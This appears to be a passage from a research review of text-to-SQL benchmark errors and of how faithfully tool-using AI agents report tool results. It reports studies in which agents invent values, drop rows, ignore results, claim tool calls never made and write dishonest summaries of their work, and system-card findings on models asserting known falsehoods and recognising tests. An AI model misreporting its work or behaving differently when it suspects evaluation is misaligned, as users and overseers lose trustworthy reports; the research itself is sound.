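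These figures don't apply directly to the best scores of 2026, because the audit used the Spider 2.0-Snow references from August 2025 and the maintainers updated them that October. But if many of the faults remained, a system could approach 97% only by reproducing them. In seven of the audited questions, for example, an answer passed only if the system removed quotation marks from the output, although the question didn't include that instruction.

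### Why the counts differ so much

Other audits have reported very different error rates for BIRD:

| Audit | What it covered | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Development set, 1,534 questions | 6.9% (106) |
| Zhou and colleagues, by hand | Random 200 from the development set | 34% (68) |
| Zhou and colleagues, with SALUS | Development set after a November 2025 update | About 37% |
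| Jin and Zhu | Mini-Dev, 498 questions | 52.8% (263) |
| Zhu and Choi | Random 2,500 from the training set | 61.1% |

Much of the difference comes from how thoroughly each team looked for errors. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o flag suspicious queries and then checked its findings by hand, so their count of 106 is a minimum. Zhu and Choi measured how much this kind of screening misses. Their reviewing agent, which ran on the stronger o3, was right in 90.6% of the cases it flagged but found only 24.5% of the errors. If GPT-4o also found about a quarter, the true number would be around 430, or 28% of the development set. This estimate is rough because the models and questions differ, but it closes most of the gap with Zhou and colleagues' figures.

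Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026), in *SALUS*, describe an automatic auditor that compares the reference with queries from four models: GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It applies 44 simple tests, such as whether the results match and whether a "how many" question led to a count. It then learns which model to trust for which kind of query. SALUS flagged 571 of the 1,534 questions, or 37.2%. To correct for its mistakes, the researchers compared its verdicts with their own on 200 questions. It had caught 86% of the faulty references and wrongly flagged 9% of the sound ones. If *e* is the true error rate, then

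0.372 = 0.86*e* + 0.09(1 − *e*),

which gives *e* ≈ 0.37. The 95% confidence interval runs from 30% to 43%.

The remaining differences come partly from what each audit covered and what it counted as an error. Jin and Zhu counted a question as faulty if any part of it was, including an unclear output format, and Zhu and Choi also corrected questions and hints. Auditors can also judge the same query differently. The two doctoral students who labelled questions for Zhou and colleagues knew SQL well and had plenty of time, but they agreed on whether the query was right for only 86% of the questions, and two professors settled the rest.

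Zhou and colleagues calculate that errors at this rate could explain any gap of less than 5.09 points between two systems on the development set. That would make the leading system indistinguishable from the next 20. They assume that every correction changes the gap by the largest possible amount, so the true threshold is probably lower. Still, a lead of one or two points is weak evidence that one system is better than another.

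### Are the errors only ambiguities?

A defender of these tests could argue that many of the counted errors are ambiguities, where an expert chose one of two sensible readings and an auditor later preferred the other. This argument has some merit, since ambiguity appears in 78 of Jin and Zhu's 263 faulty BIRD questions and in 18 of the 76 from Spider 2.0-Snow.

But removing all of those questions, including any that also had other faults, would still leave error rates of 37% and 48%. Zhou and colleagues classed only 14 of their 166 confirmed errors as ambiguities. Before the audit, the maintainers of Spider 2.0 had also rewritten 71 of the 121 questions to make them clearer. According to Jin and Zhu, this lowered the error rate only from 66.1% to 62.8% and introduced new faults in six questions.

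The best evidence for the reply comes from a version of BIRD Mini-Dev in which experts corrected the queries but left the questions and hints as they were. They changed only 16.1% of the queries, but that means about one in six was wrong even by a lenient standard, under which a query that follows a mistaken hint can stand. In Jin and Zhu's sample of 100 questions, CHESS still rose from 62% to 80% when they corrected only the queries, which also suggests that clearing up ambiguities isn't the main reason scores changed.

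If a question has two good answers and the scoring accepts only one, a system can lose the point for a sensible reading. *NL2SQLBench* (2026) gives an example in which BIRD's reference returns two columns and the scoring rejects a legitimate alternative.

### What a reference answer is worth

The experts who wrote these references also made silent mistranslations. Their queries ran and returned plausible results, and BIRD's built-in review didn't catch the errors. Five doctoral students and engineers from industry later revised the development set, but 47 of the 68 errors in Zhou and colleagues' random sample remained. A reference answer is therefore good evidence about what a question means, but it can be wrong.

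When a system and a reference disagree, either could be wrong, and agreement among systems can help show which. Klopfenstein and colleagues found 36 questions on which all ten systems passed the ordinary test even though their queries differed from the reference. The reference was faulty in 31 cases, the question was ambiguous in three, and the systems were wrong in only two. Agreement is less helpful when the systems share a source of error. SALUS missed three of seven errors that came from inconsistent data, because all four models queried the same flawed tables.

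Models trained on faulty references can also learn their errors. Zhu and Choi trained one model on uncorrected BIRD data, and it used DISTINCT correctly in only 5 of the 30 problems that needed it. Training on corrected data worked much better, and their best model reached 94.2% on the corrected Mini-Dev. So faulty references can make good systems score too low, as well as hide their mistakes.

*NL2SQLBench* advises companies to have a person review any query that runs but that automatic scoring marks as wrong, since the reference itself is often wrong. That review won't find wrong queries that passed by coincidence. Companies also need to test on more varied data to catch those, such as a course with exactly 30 students.

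## Do agents report what their tools returned?

The scoring programs for text-to-SQL read each query's result straight from the database. A user reads what the agent writes about that result, which can be wrong even when the query was right. Suppose the shop's agent has understood the manager's question about March perfectly. It can still misreport the outcome in at least six ways:

| Kind of misreport | What the database returned | What the agent tells the manager |
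|---|---|---|
| Altered value | 300 euros | "330 euros" |
| Dropped row | Orders 1 and 3 | "There was one order, number 1" |
| Ignored result | 300 euros | "About 500 euros", which seems typical for such a shop |
| Invented value | An unreadable value | "280 euros" |
| False reason for not answering | An unreadable value | "I'm not allowed to see sales figures" |
| Claim about a call never made | Nothing, because no query ran | "I checked the database, and the total is 300 euros" |

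It is easier to prove that an agent misreported a result than that it ran the wrong query. Whether a query should count cancelled orders as spending depends on what the manager meant, but anyone who has the tool result can compare it with the answer. Researchers can therefore fix the result in advance and check what a model writes about it. The manager usually sees only the answer, so she can't make the comparison.

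### Copying a table

The simplest report an agent can make is a copy of what its tool returned, as when a flight-search agent shows a traveller the list of flights it got from a search service. Hoang, in *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents*, tested this step in 2026 with 50 queries on a commercial flight-search agent. Hoang gave the agent lists of flights saved from real searches and told it to present each list in a fixed way. The agent didn't have to interpret a traveller's question, so any error arose in the report.

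The agent's model wrote out each list in three formats: a table, JSON (structured text that other programs can read), and JSON that the software forced into a set pattern. In a fourth condition, software sent the records directly to the traveller's screen without the model writing them out. There were 200 trials across the four conditions.

In each of the three written formats, the model corrupted 11% to 13% of the cells. It gave wrong times, shortened names and left out rows, all without any error message. Forcing the JSON to follow a pattern didn't improve the average, since a pattern can require a departure time in every row but can't ensure that the time is correct. It did help with the longest lists, where the other two formats lost rows or stopped partway, though it was slower. Direct delivery corrupted nothing, because the model never touches the values. It was also faster, and the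 ordinary table took 3.8 times as long.

Hoang's scoring gives a list zero if it has the wrong number of rows, however accurate those rows are. A few shortened lists can therefore account for much of the 11% to 13%, and a typical list may have fewer than one wrong cell in eight. The rule is strict because a traveller can't book a flight that the agent left out.

The number of rows matters a great deal. In *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count*, a follow-up on the same kind of agent, Hoang (2026) took saved flight lists for six routes, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash only the first part of each, and always asked for the afternoon departures. The model returned exactly the right table in 83% of runs with 5 rows, but in 6% with 100 rows. In the alternative design, the model turned the request into filter settings, and software applied the filter to the stored records and delivered the rows.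 That design was right in all 93 runs.

This test mixes reporting with selection, since the model had to pick out the afternoon flights itself, which a tool could have done. But the model also dropped rows when it only had to copy. In one conversation it showed 55 of 74 flights. The traveller then asked for the afternoon flights, of which there were 11. The model worked from its own shortened list and returned 45.

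Hoang examined 99 such failures by hand. In 96 of them, almost every value in the rows was genuine, but the set of rows was wrong. A traveller who checked a few of the flights on the airline's website would have found no errors.

More capable models handled longer tables. On a single list of 198 flights, accuracy collapsed at fewer than 10 rows for GPT-4o-mini, between 10 and 25 for Claude Haiku 4.5, and between 50 and 100 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Pro made no mistakes up to 25 rows and was right half the time with all 198. GPT-4o-mini often produced broken JSON, and Claude Haiku sometimes stated the number of flights correctly but left out the table. A user would notice either of those failures, but not the rows missing from Gemini's tables.

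Hoang also ran 24 scripted conversations three times each. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the design in which the model rewrote the table gave a fully correct answer 45.7% of the time, compared with 92.3% for direct delivery. Switching to Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the rewriting design's rate to 72.0%. Direct delivery removed the copying errors but not the formulation errors. In 22 of its 26 failures, the model had chosen the wrong filter settings.

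All of this evidence comes from flight data at one company, AwardWise, which employs Hoang and already used direct delivery. The models are also no longer current, and newer ones can presumably copy longer tables. But newer models still make mistakes of this general kind. In *DataSpace*, for example, Grok 4.5 added and omitted columns.

### Ignoring the result

A model can also call a tool and then answer from memory. Soni (2026), in *ToolFailBench*, tested how often this happens using 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. For the 750 tasks that need a tool, Soni wrote tool results that differ from the value a model is likely to remember. A share price, for example, might differ from the one in the model's training data. If the model gives a different price from the one the tool returned, it has ignored the tool. The other 250 tasks need no tool and test whether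 the model calls one anyway. A rule-based program and two language models labelled each answer, and Soni used the majority label.

Nineteen models completed the test. The best, Grok-4.3, called the tool and used its result properly in 86.33% of the 750 tasks. That is not its success rate in the report step, because most of its failures were tasks where it never called the tool and had nothing to report. Among tasks where it did make a call, the rate was

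86.33 / (86.33 + 1.74 + 0.13) = 97.9%,

where 1.74 is the percentage of tasks in which it ignored the result and 0.13 the percentage in which it added invented details. The same calculation for some of the other models gives the last column here (all figures are percentages):

| Model | Clean tool use | No call | Result ignored | Details invented | Clean use after a call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
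| Grok-4.3 | 86.33 | 11.80 | 1.74 | 0.13 | 97.9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.33 | 19.87 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 99.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.28 | 15.64 | 4.41 | 0.67 | 94.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79.14 | 14.17 | 5.48 | 1.20 | 92.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.28 | 28.53 | 5.11 | 1.08 | 91.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.58 | 24.23 | 11.17 | 2.02 | 82.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.32 | 20.64 | 30.43 | 1.61 | 59.6 |

Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 Mini have nearly the same overall score, but GPT-5.4 Mini misreported results about eight times as often. Qwen3.6-27B lost its points by not calling the tool, which is easier to catch afterwards because a missing call is obvious in the log. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-7B also have similar scores, but Llama-3.1-70B called a tool in 77.73% of the tasks that needed none, while Qwen2.5-7B called none in those tasks.

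Every model except the two Llama models, which date from 2024, used the result properly in 91% to 99% of the tasks where it made a call. The remaining models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok-4-1-Fast-Reasoning, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-4.7-Flash, QwQ-32B, two Gemma models and five more Qwen models. The 19 models did not include the largest ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

By the rule-based program's count, the median model (again without the Llamas) also ignored the tool's result more often in finance tasks (12.24%) than in cybersecurity tasks (0.68%). Soni suggests that memorized share prices and market values compete with the tool's figures. The true gap may be smaller, because the program sometimes marks a faithful paraphrase as a failure and the labellers agreed with each other least about finance.

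This test deliberately uses tool results that contradict what the model remembers. Most real results don't, so the model will probably ignore them less often. When a result does contradict the model's memory, the tool may be wrong, and whether an agent should then defer to it is a separate problem. Each task is also a single question with a short answer, so the test can't reveal dropped rows like those Hoang found.

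Longer conversations give a model more opportunities to make mistakes. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) studied τ-bench, which tests how agents help simulated customers of an airline and an online shop. τ-bench mainly checks whether the agent reached the right outcome, so an agent can pass after telling the customer something false. The paper calls this a corrupt success, and reports that 27% to 78% of the runs that passed, depending on the model and the domain, contained at least one violation.

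Most of those violations had little to do with tool results. They concerned company policy, the customer's wishes or actions the agent shouldn't have taken. Faithfulness to tool data had its own score, the share of conversations in which everything the agent said about the data matched what the tools had returned:

| Model | Online shop | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 91% | 91% |
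| Mistral-Large-3 | 59% | 45% |

GPT-5's record is very good, given that these conversations averaged more than 20 turns and one false statement was enough to fail. Mistral's errors included wrong arithmetic in refunds and made-up flight details. GPT-5 also judged the conversations, including its own. Cao and colleagues checked 150 randomly chosen judgements by hand and confirmed 89.3% of them.

### When the tool returns nothing usable

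Sethi and Kenzhebayev built a test in which the tool never returns anything worth reporting, whereas in the tests discussed so far it nearly always did. Their test covers 16 fictional internal systems, such as a bank's accounts and a warehouse's stock, and eight kinds of tool failure. There are eight items for each combination of system and failure, or 1,024 in all. The model has to call the tool, and every retry returns the same unusable result.

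In one question, for example, the user asks for an account balance. The tool returns the status "ok" and the value "#Zx!!". An honest agent says the service returned an unreadable value. A dishonest one makes up a balance, such as $4,182.30, reports "#Zx!!" as the balance, or says it can't access account balances, even though the tool exists for that purpose.

The main model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled its answers. The 14.10% rate of dishonest responses comes from the 688 requests for something the tool was meant to provide. On the other 336, a refusal such as "this tool doesn't hold that information" is true, but Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to label it a false excuse. A human annotator checked ten of those labels and confirmed none.

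Two of the eight failures are signalled, which means that the result declares an error. The other six are unsignalled and arrive marked as successes. The model had a short prompt, similar to one a company might use, that told it to base its answer on the value the tool returned. Each row of the table covers 86 items:

| What the tool returned | Status | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|
| A placeholder such as "[REDACTED]" | ok | 45.3% |
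| A corrupted value | ok | 23.3% |
| Outdated information or an expired value | ok | 18.6% |
| Data without the field it needed | ok | 14.0% |
| An empty result | ok | 8.1% |
| Text cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| A server error | error | 0.0% |
| A timeout | error | 0.0% |

The model was honest about every failure that carried an error status. Across the six kinds of failure that didn't, 18.8% of its responses were dishonest, so the overall rate of 14.10% depends on the mix of failures the researchers included. If half of the failures had carried an error status instead of a quarter, the overall rate would have been 9.4%.

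Sethi and Kenzhebayev count it as a fabrication when a model repeats "#Zx!!" or "[REDACTED]" as the answer, but such answers wouldn't deceive a user. The two kinds of failure with the highest rates both leave something in the field for the model to repeat, so the rate of invented figures is probably well below 45.3%. An outdated value presented as current is more dangerous because it looks normal.

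False reasons for not answering were rare. The figures imply that only one of the 97 dishonest responses with this prompt gave such a reason, and the rest were fabrications. Without the instruction to rely on the tool's value, about a dozen responses gave false reasons, but the total rate of dishonesty fell to 10.17%. The instruction was meant to keep answers tied to the tool, but when the tool returned nothing useful, three other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, also fabricated more often with it, by 6 to 17 percentage points.

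Developers often build agents with ready-made frameworks that come with their own prompts. Sethi and Kenzhebayev read the prompts of nine frameworks and found no instructions for what the model should do when a tool fails. They tested three of the prompts. With CrewAI's, which has the firmest requirement for a final answer, 24.67% of responses were dishonest, though this was in a slightly different version of the test.

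The same pattern appeared in Hoang's flight-search agent. In one early test, the search component never ran. When the traveller then asked for flights under a certain price in points, the agent had no results to filter, so it invented a plausible table in the correct format. It went on filtering that table for five more turns. When the search failed in the same way under the direct-delivery design, the traveller saw an empty table.

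The agent's prompt had encouraged fabrication until Hoang fixed it. Even after the fix, the model sometimes invented a row or two when it received no data. Across 1,306 turns from before and after the fix, it never invented a table when it had received the one it needed. Missing data and long tables therefore cause different errors, and the better prompt did little to prevent dropped rows.

*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) gives a broader reason to worry about bad tool results. It tested seven models in 15,456 cases, disturbing in turn the tool's interface, the user's request, the tool's output and the surrounding software. Disturbed tool output was the main limit on performance.

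### Making the model declare a failure

Sethi and Kenzhebayev tried several changes to the prompt. The most effective one required the model to begin its answer with a line giving the retrieval status as OK or FAILED. With this change, dishonest responses fell from 97 (14.10%) to 6 (0.87%). The model did better on 92 items and worse on one.

Two other changes told the model to check that the result contained what the user had asked for, but didn't give it a status to declare. The rate fell to 4.51% when this check replaced the instruction to rely on the tool, and to 6.54% when that instruction stayed in place. The researchers conclude that models fabricate largely because the prompt names no alternative to answering.

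The successful instruction may have worked partly because it lists what counts as a failure, including empty results, redacted placeholders and unreadable text. These are nearly the same categories as in the test, and agents might more often miss a failure that isn't on the list.

A bigger gap is that every result in the test was unusable, so a model that always wrote FAILED would have scored perfectly. The test can't show how often the status line would make a model reject good data. A company should measure that before using the status line.

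Adding the instruction to the frameworks' own prompts also helped, though less. CrewAI's rate fell from 28.29% to 6.09% on the half of the domains held back for testing. LlamaIndex's fell from 13.41% to 3.56% and smolagents' from 12.06% to 5.81%.

Software can read the status line as well. When the model declared a failure, its answer was honest more than 99% of the time. When it left the line out, it fabricated a value in nearly half of its answers, so a missing line is a strong warning. Sethi and Kenzhebayev also propose turning unsignalled failures into signalled ones before the model sees them, for example with a small program that replaces "[REDACTED]" with an error. They haven't tested this, but the zeros in their table suggest it would work for any failure the program can recognise.

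This experiment has limits similar to those of the others. The tools were simulated, one model produced most of the results, and the model that judged its answers came from the same family. One person checked the judge's labels on 30 answers. Still, the difference between signalled and unsignalled failures is large, and it appears with every prompt for which the researchers broke down the results by type of failure.

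### Claims about calls that never happened

An agent can describe a tool result without having called a tool. Gurram (2026) tested 13 models for this in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, using simulated tools for calendars, weather, medical records and shopping. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B never did it, but Gemini 2.0 Flash did in 38.5% of runs and Hermes 3, a small model based on Llama 3.1, in 42.5%. These figures are minimums because the detection rule missed about a third of the cases that a language model flagged.

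The cause was mostly the software around the models. No tool ran in 469 runs with commercial models, and in 462 of those the model had written a tool call and a final answer in the same output. The software prioritized the final answer and ended the run without sending the call to the tool. If the task was to look up the weather in Mumbai, the answer was in effect the forecast the model expected.

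Agents that use a provider's built-in tool calling avoid most of this problem, because the model normally stops after the call and waits for the result. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of runs with Gurram's software and in 93.5% with built-in calling. The high rates are therefore more a warning about how developers build agents than a measure of current models.

The same behavior appears elsewhere. In ToolFailBench, a small model called glm-4-9b made no proper tool calls, yet in some answers it named a tool as its source and gave plausible values. GPT-5 made a related mistake on τ-bench. It sometimes asked a customer to confirm an action and said it would carry it out, but never made the tool call.

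People who see only the answer can easily accept such claims. In Gurram's study, three annotators judged 100 runs against task descriptions. By majority vote, they accepted at least eight in which the agent had described a plausible result without running any tool. A program that looked for words from the task description did worse. It passed 63.4% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers, while a check of the actual calls and results passed 5.6%.

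A simple safeguard also performed badly. Gurram had a monitor block any answer from GPT-4o-mini that contained a number absent from the tool results. By the study's rougher scoring, only 24% of the 62 blocked answers were wrong, a lower share than among all answers. This was partly because the monitor counted list numbering and parts of dates as unsupported figures, which a useful check has to separate from claims about the data.

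### What Anthropic's tests show

Many of the models in these experiments are at least a year old. AI companies publish system cards, which describe how they tested a new model, and Anthropic's include some measurements closely related to whether a model reports what its tools returned.

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that earlier Claude models often made up tool calls and results and presented them as real. Anthropic tested this with prompts that called for a capability the model didn't have. Claude Opus 4.6 avoided making something up in 26.0% of cases, compared with 84.8% for Mythos Preview, which typically said it lacked the tool and offered an alternative.

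Another test measures how honestly a model summarises its own coding work, including tool results such as whether a program passed its tests. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a guide to the June card, gives the rate of dishonest summaries as 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 4.6% for Fable 5. The improvement is large, but the high rate for Sonnet 4.6 suggests that the test uses situations likely to produce dishonest summaries, so neither figure is a good estimate for everyday work.

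The trend seems to have continued. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than previous models to hallucinate inputs or falsely claim to have completed a task. But Anthropic also found it less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. Mythos 5.1 more often followed instructions to assert something it knew to be false if it judged the harm to be low.

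These are a company's tests of its own products, and models increasingly recognise tests. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses the card for the next model, Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's analysis indicated that in 43% of the transcripts from its behavioural audit, the model had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema argues that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour. If models report their results more carefully when they suspect a test, the published rates are too favourable.

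### How reliable is the report step?

The example that multiplied the three steps assumed that a model accurately reports 95% of correct results. For short results, that figure now looks reasonable or slightly low. After calling a tool, most models in ToolFailBench reported results about that accurately or better, even when the results were chosen to contradict what the models remembered. GPT-5 also rarely misstated tool data in whole conversations with customers.

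To see how much failed calls add to the errors, suppose an agent makes 1,000 calls, of which 950 return short, usable results, 30 fail with an error status and 20 fail without one. If the agent accurately reports 98% of the usable results, it gets 19 of them wrong. At the rates Sethi and Kenzhebayev found, it misreports none of the signalled failures and about 4 of the unsignalled ones. It therefore reports 97.7% of all calls correctly, and most of its errors concern calls that worked.

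These rates come from different models and tests, so the total is only a rough guide. A status line could prevent most of the 4 errors but none of the 19. If the tool returned empty or outdated data with an "ok" status 200 times instead of 20, the agent would misreport about 38 of these unsignalled failures instead of 4.

Long results make a much bigger difference. If each call returned 100 rows that the model had to filter and rewrite, a model like Gemini 2.5 Flash would get most of the answers wrong, and Gemini 2.5 Pro would get about a third wrong. Newer models may do better, but a developer can avoid the risk by having software deliver the table. For the manager's question about March, the tool returns one number under a clear heading, so a current model will very probably report it correctly. The greater risk for her is still that the number doesn't answer the question she asked.

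## When should an agent trust a tool's result, and can it be trained to?

An agent that reports every tool result exactly will also report the wrong ones. If the shop's agent totals orders by delivery region, the database returns 380 euros, and the agent faithfully gives the manager that wrong figure. An agent that doubted its tools might catch some wrong figures, but it would also discard some right ones.

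Several research teams have measured which way agents lean by altering a tool's results before the agent sees them.

### What agents do with altered results

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models with three tools:

- **Web search.** Agents answered 418 factual questions. Another model rewrote the search results to include a wrong answer that was easy to confuse with the right one, such as a former German chancellor instead of the current one.
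- **A sub-agent**, meaning a second language model that summarises documents on request. The researchers replaced one main claim in each summary.
- **A code interpreter.** Agents solved 300 arithmetic problems. Software multiplied or divided every number in the output by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed the sign in half of the problems.

The adoption rate is how often the agent used the altered content in its final answer, among cases where that content had reached it. The override rate is the same figure for questions that the model usually answered correctly without a tool. These are averages over the 14 models:

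| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code interpreter | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The override rate is better evidence than the adoption rate that agents trust tools too much. The models couldn't answer almost half of the search questions by themselves, so relying on the results for those was sensible. The override rate also includes some reasonable deference, since some facts, such as who is chancellor, can change after a model's training ends. But for search it stayed above half even for facts that never change. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several switched to Albert II, a monkey that never reached orbit, after reading altered results.

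Override rates varied most between models with the code interpreter. They were 4.7% for Muse Glimmer-30B and 7.1% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, but between 49% and 60% for four GPT models that solved at least 85% of the problems unaided. In a comparison of six models, agents adopted 40.2% of the wrong values from tool calls, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same output. Those two conditions also differed in whether the agent had tools available, so the source of the values may not explain the whole gap.

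On a smaller set of search questions, even the strongest models tested (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6) each adopted about half of the altered answers, with override rates of 33% to 40%.

### Doubts that never reach the user

Agents often noticed that something was wrong but still gave the user the wrong number. Yang and colleagues read the reasoning of two Qwen models in runs where they had adopted a wrong number from the code interpreter. The reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of these runs, respectively, and contained the correct value in 73% and 64%. Across search and code, only 4.2% of the answers that adopted altered content included a warning. Without Muse, which warned far more often than the rest, the figure was 1.5%.

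Agents can also recover from a wrong tool result without saying so. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* started from successful runs on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. The researchers replaced one essential tool result in each run, then let the agent continue with unaltered tool results. They did this 3,175 times with three models. Agents still reached the right answer in 87.5% of judged runs, but in 54.8% they did so without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. They often noticed missing or obviously irrelevant evidence, but usually missed wrong evidence that read well.

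The recovery rate is high partly because of the experiment's design. Every run had succeeded before the researchers altered it, and the agent could find the right information again with its next search. The rate also varied by model, with GPT-4.1 recovering in 94% to 98% of cases and Llama-3.3-70B in 71% to 78%.

### One wrong result or several

*When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) tests data agents in a situation closer to the shop's. Its benchmark, ToxicBench, uses small tables of sales, stock and similar records. Software alters what a query or program returns but leaves the tables unchanged, so the agent can always go back to the original rows. In one task, Store B has the highest revenue, at $450,000, but the tool attributes that amount to Store A. Checking whether the amount is plausible won't expose this error.

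With unaltered tool results, agents running on a GPT model in three common frameworks solved 92% to 99% of the 118 tasks. With altered results, their success rates fell by 26 to 39 percentage points.

Tao and Yin then tested several ways of recovering, using Claude Haiku 4.5. The software altered only the first suitable result, and these were the success rates:

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
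| One attempt | 89% |
| Two separate attempts, keeping the second answer | 100% |
| A second attempt that checks the first answer | 90% |
| The same check, with a list of things to look for | 97% |

A plain retry did best, although its small lead over the checklist could be due to chance. It worked largely because the second attempt could get accurate data. It also raised the average time from 17 seconds to 36.

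In a separate experiment with 24 tasks, each run twice, retries succeeded all 48 times when the software returned unaltered data and never when it altered every relevant value again. Tao and Yin also ran 1,572 trials in which later results could be altered. In 101 of them, the agent made a relevant check and still gave the wrong answer. In 78 of those 101, every relevant check had also returned altered data, so the agent had little basis for correcting itself.

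Experiments that alter a tool's results only partly reproduce what happens when an agent mistranslates a question into a query. In these experiments the agent's request is usually sound and the result is false, so asking again can help. When the agent totals by delivery region, the database correctly answers the wrong query, and rerunning that query will return 380 every time. If the agent writes a new query, it might choose the right column, but the same model reading the same schema could easily repeat its mistake.

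The agent also has less to compare the result with. It may know about Laika, but not what northern customers spent in March. However, it can reread its own query and notice the wrong column, while rereading a sound query won't reveal that software changed a number afterwards. We therefore can't infer from the adoption rates how often agents would accept the results of their own mistranslations. The rates do show that agents often pass on a wrong result even when they have good reason to doubt it.

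### When the tool's result should win

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning*, propose a rule for how much weight a tool deserves. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives to the correct answer before using the tool, and *q* the probability that the tool's evidence supports. The rule combines their log-odds, where logit(*p*) means ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). If the tool gets a weight λ between 0 and 1, the revised probability *r* satisfies

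logit(*r*) = (1 − λ) logit(*p*) + λ logit(*q*).

For example, suppose the model gives the correct answer a 90% chance, the tool's evidence supports it at 60%, and both get equal weight. The odds are 9 to 1 and 1.5 to 1, and averaging their logarithms gives about 3.7 to 1, or 79%, so using the tool has made the model less likely to answer correctly. If the model had started at 20% and the tool's evidence had supported the answer at 90%, the chance would have risen to 60%. Zhao and colleagues prove that, under this rule, the best weight for the tool is zero whenever the model's own log-odds are at least as high as those it can expect from the tool.

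The data fit this pattern. When Qwen3-Coder-30B's own support for the correct answer exceeded the tool's estimated support, using the tool turned a right answer into a wrong one in 15.2% of cases, compared with 0.5% otherwise. In one case, the model switched to a wrong answer even though the tool was right. A multiple-choice question asked how many ways there are to choose 82 things from 85, and the correct option gave both the number 98,770 and an equivalent formula. The model was 99% sure of that option. Python confirmed that the number and the formula were equal, but the model then chose the option with only the number because it seemed more direct.

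The rule treats the tool's result as a competing estimate to average with the model's own. If the tool supplied independent evidence, the odds would multiply instead. In the first example they would rise to 13.5 to 1, or 93%, and even weak support would help. An agent also can't apply the rule directly, because *p* and *q* refer to the correct answer, and the agent doesn't know which answer is correct.

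Distrust helps only if the agent has something better to rely on. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, gave the same agent honest search results, misleading ones or none. On HotpotQA, GPT-4o scored 65.8 out of 100 with honest results, 52.7 with none and 2.8 with misleading ones. Some of that drop probably came from running out of steps, since GPT-4o used an average of 7.8 of its 8 allowed steps when the results were misleading. The researchers also tried a filter that accepted a result only if repeated queries gave consistent output. With Qwen2.5-7B, the filter rejected nearly all misleading results, but scores improved only modestly because the model then had to answer from memory. The shop's agent has no memory of March sales, so if it rejects the result of 380, it must write another query or abstain.

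Ignoring a correct result is also a common error. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, studied open models trained to solve maths problems by combining reasoning with Python. In 40% to 60% of the wrong answers, the model's reasoning contradicted the tool's output, and the model followed its own reasoning in more than half of those cases. For every model and test set, at least 15% of the errors came from ignoring a correct result. In one problem, the code returned the right answer, 17, but the model answered 18 because its own reasoning had led to that number.

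Their remedy, Adaptive Tool Trust Calibration, uses the model's confidence in the code it wrote. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. The method takes the highest probability at each position in the code and calculates their geometric mean, which drops sharply if a few tokens have low probabilities. If this score reaches a set threshold, the software inserts an instruction to trust the result. Otherwise, it inserts an instruction to reconsider the reasoning and code in light of the result. The method requires no retraining, and it raised average accuracy on five maths test sets by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points for eight models.

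A model's confidence in its code is a reasonable guide to whether to trust the result when low confidence reflects muddled reasoning. It would probably be a poor guide to the delivery-region error. That query is short and uses a column with an obvious name, so a model might write it confidently and, following the method, trust 380.

Another option is to decide whether a call is worth making before making it. *ToolGate* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) examined 15,782 calls by an agent that used image tools to answer questions about pictures. Only 11.8% of the calls changed a wrong answer to a right one, while 9.9% did the reverse and the rest changed nothing. A small program that predicted which calls would be useful cut calls from 2.73 to 1.02 per question and largely preserved accuracy. This works because the model can view the picture directly, whereas the shop's agent has to use the database.

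### Instructions and reliability labels

Yang and colleagues tested three additions to the agent's instructions. One told it to compare results with what it already knew, another to verify conflicting results with more tool calls, and the third to disclose conflicts and explain its answer. The table gives accuracy with correct results, followed by the adoption rate with altered ones, averaged over six models:

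| Tool | No addition | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 94.2% / 75.4% | 90.9% / 67.6% | 94.2% / 70.0% | 93.3% / 72.0% |
| Sub-agent | 68.1% / 39.0% | 63.7% / 29.3% | 69.9% / 35.2% | 66.4% / 38.0% |
| Code interpreter | 99.8% / 40.2% | 100.0% / 31.2% | 99.9% / 30.4% | 99.9% / 38.6% |

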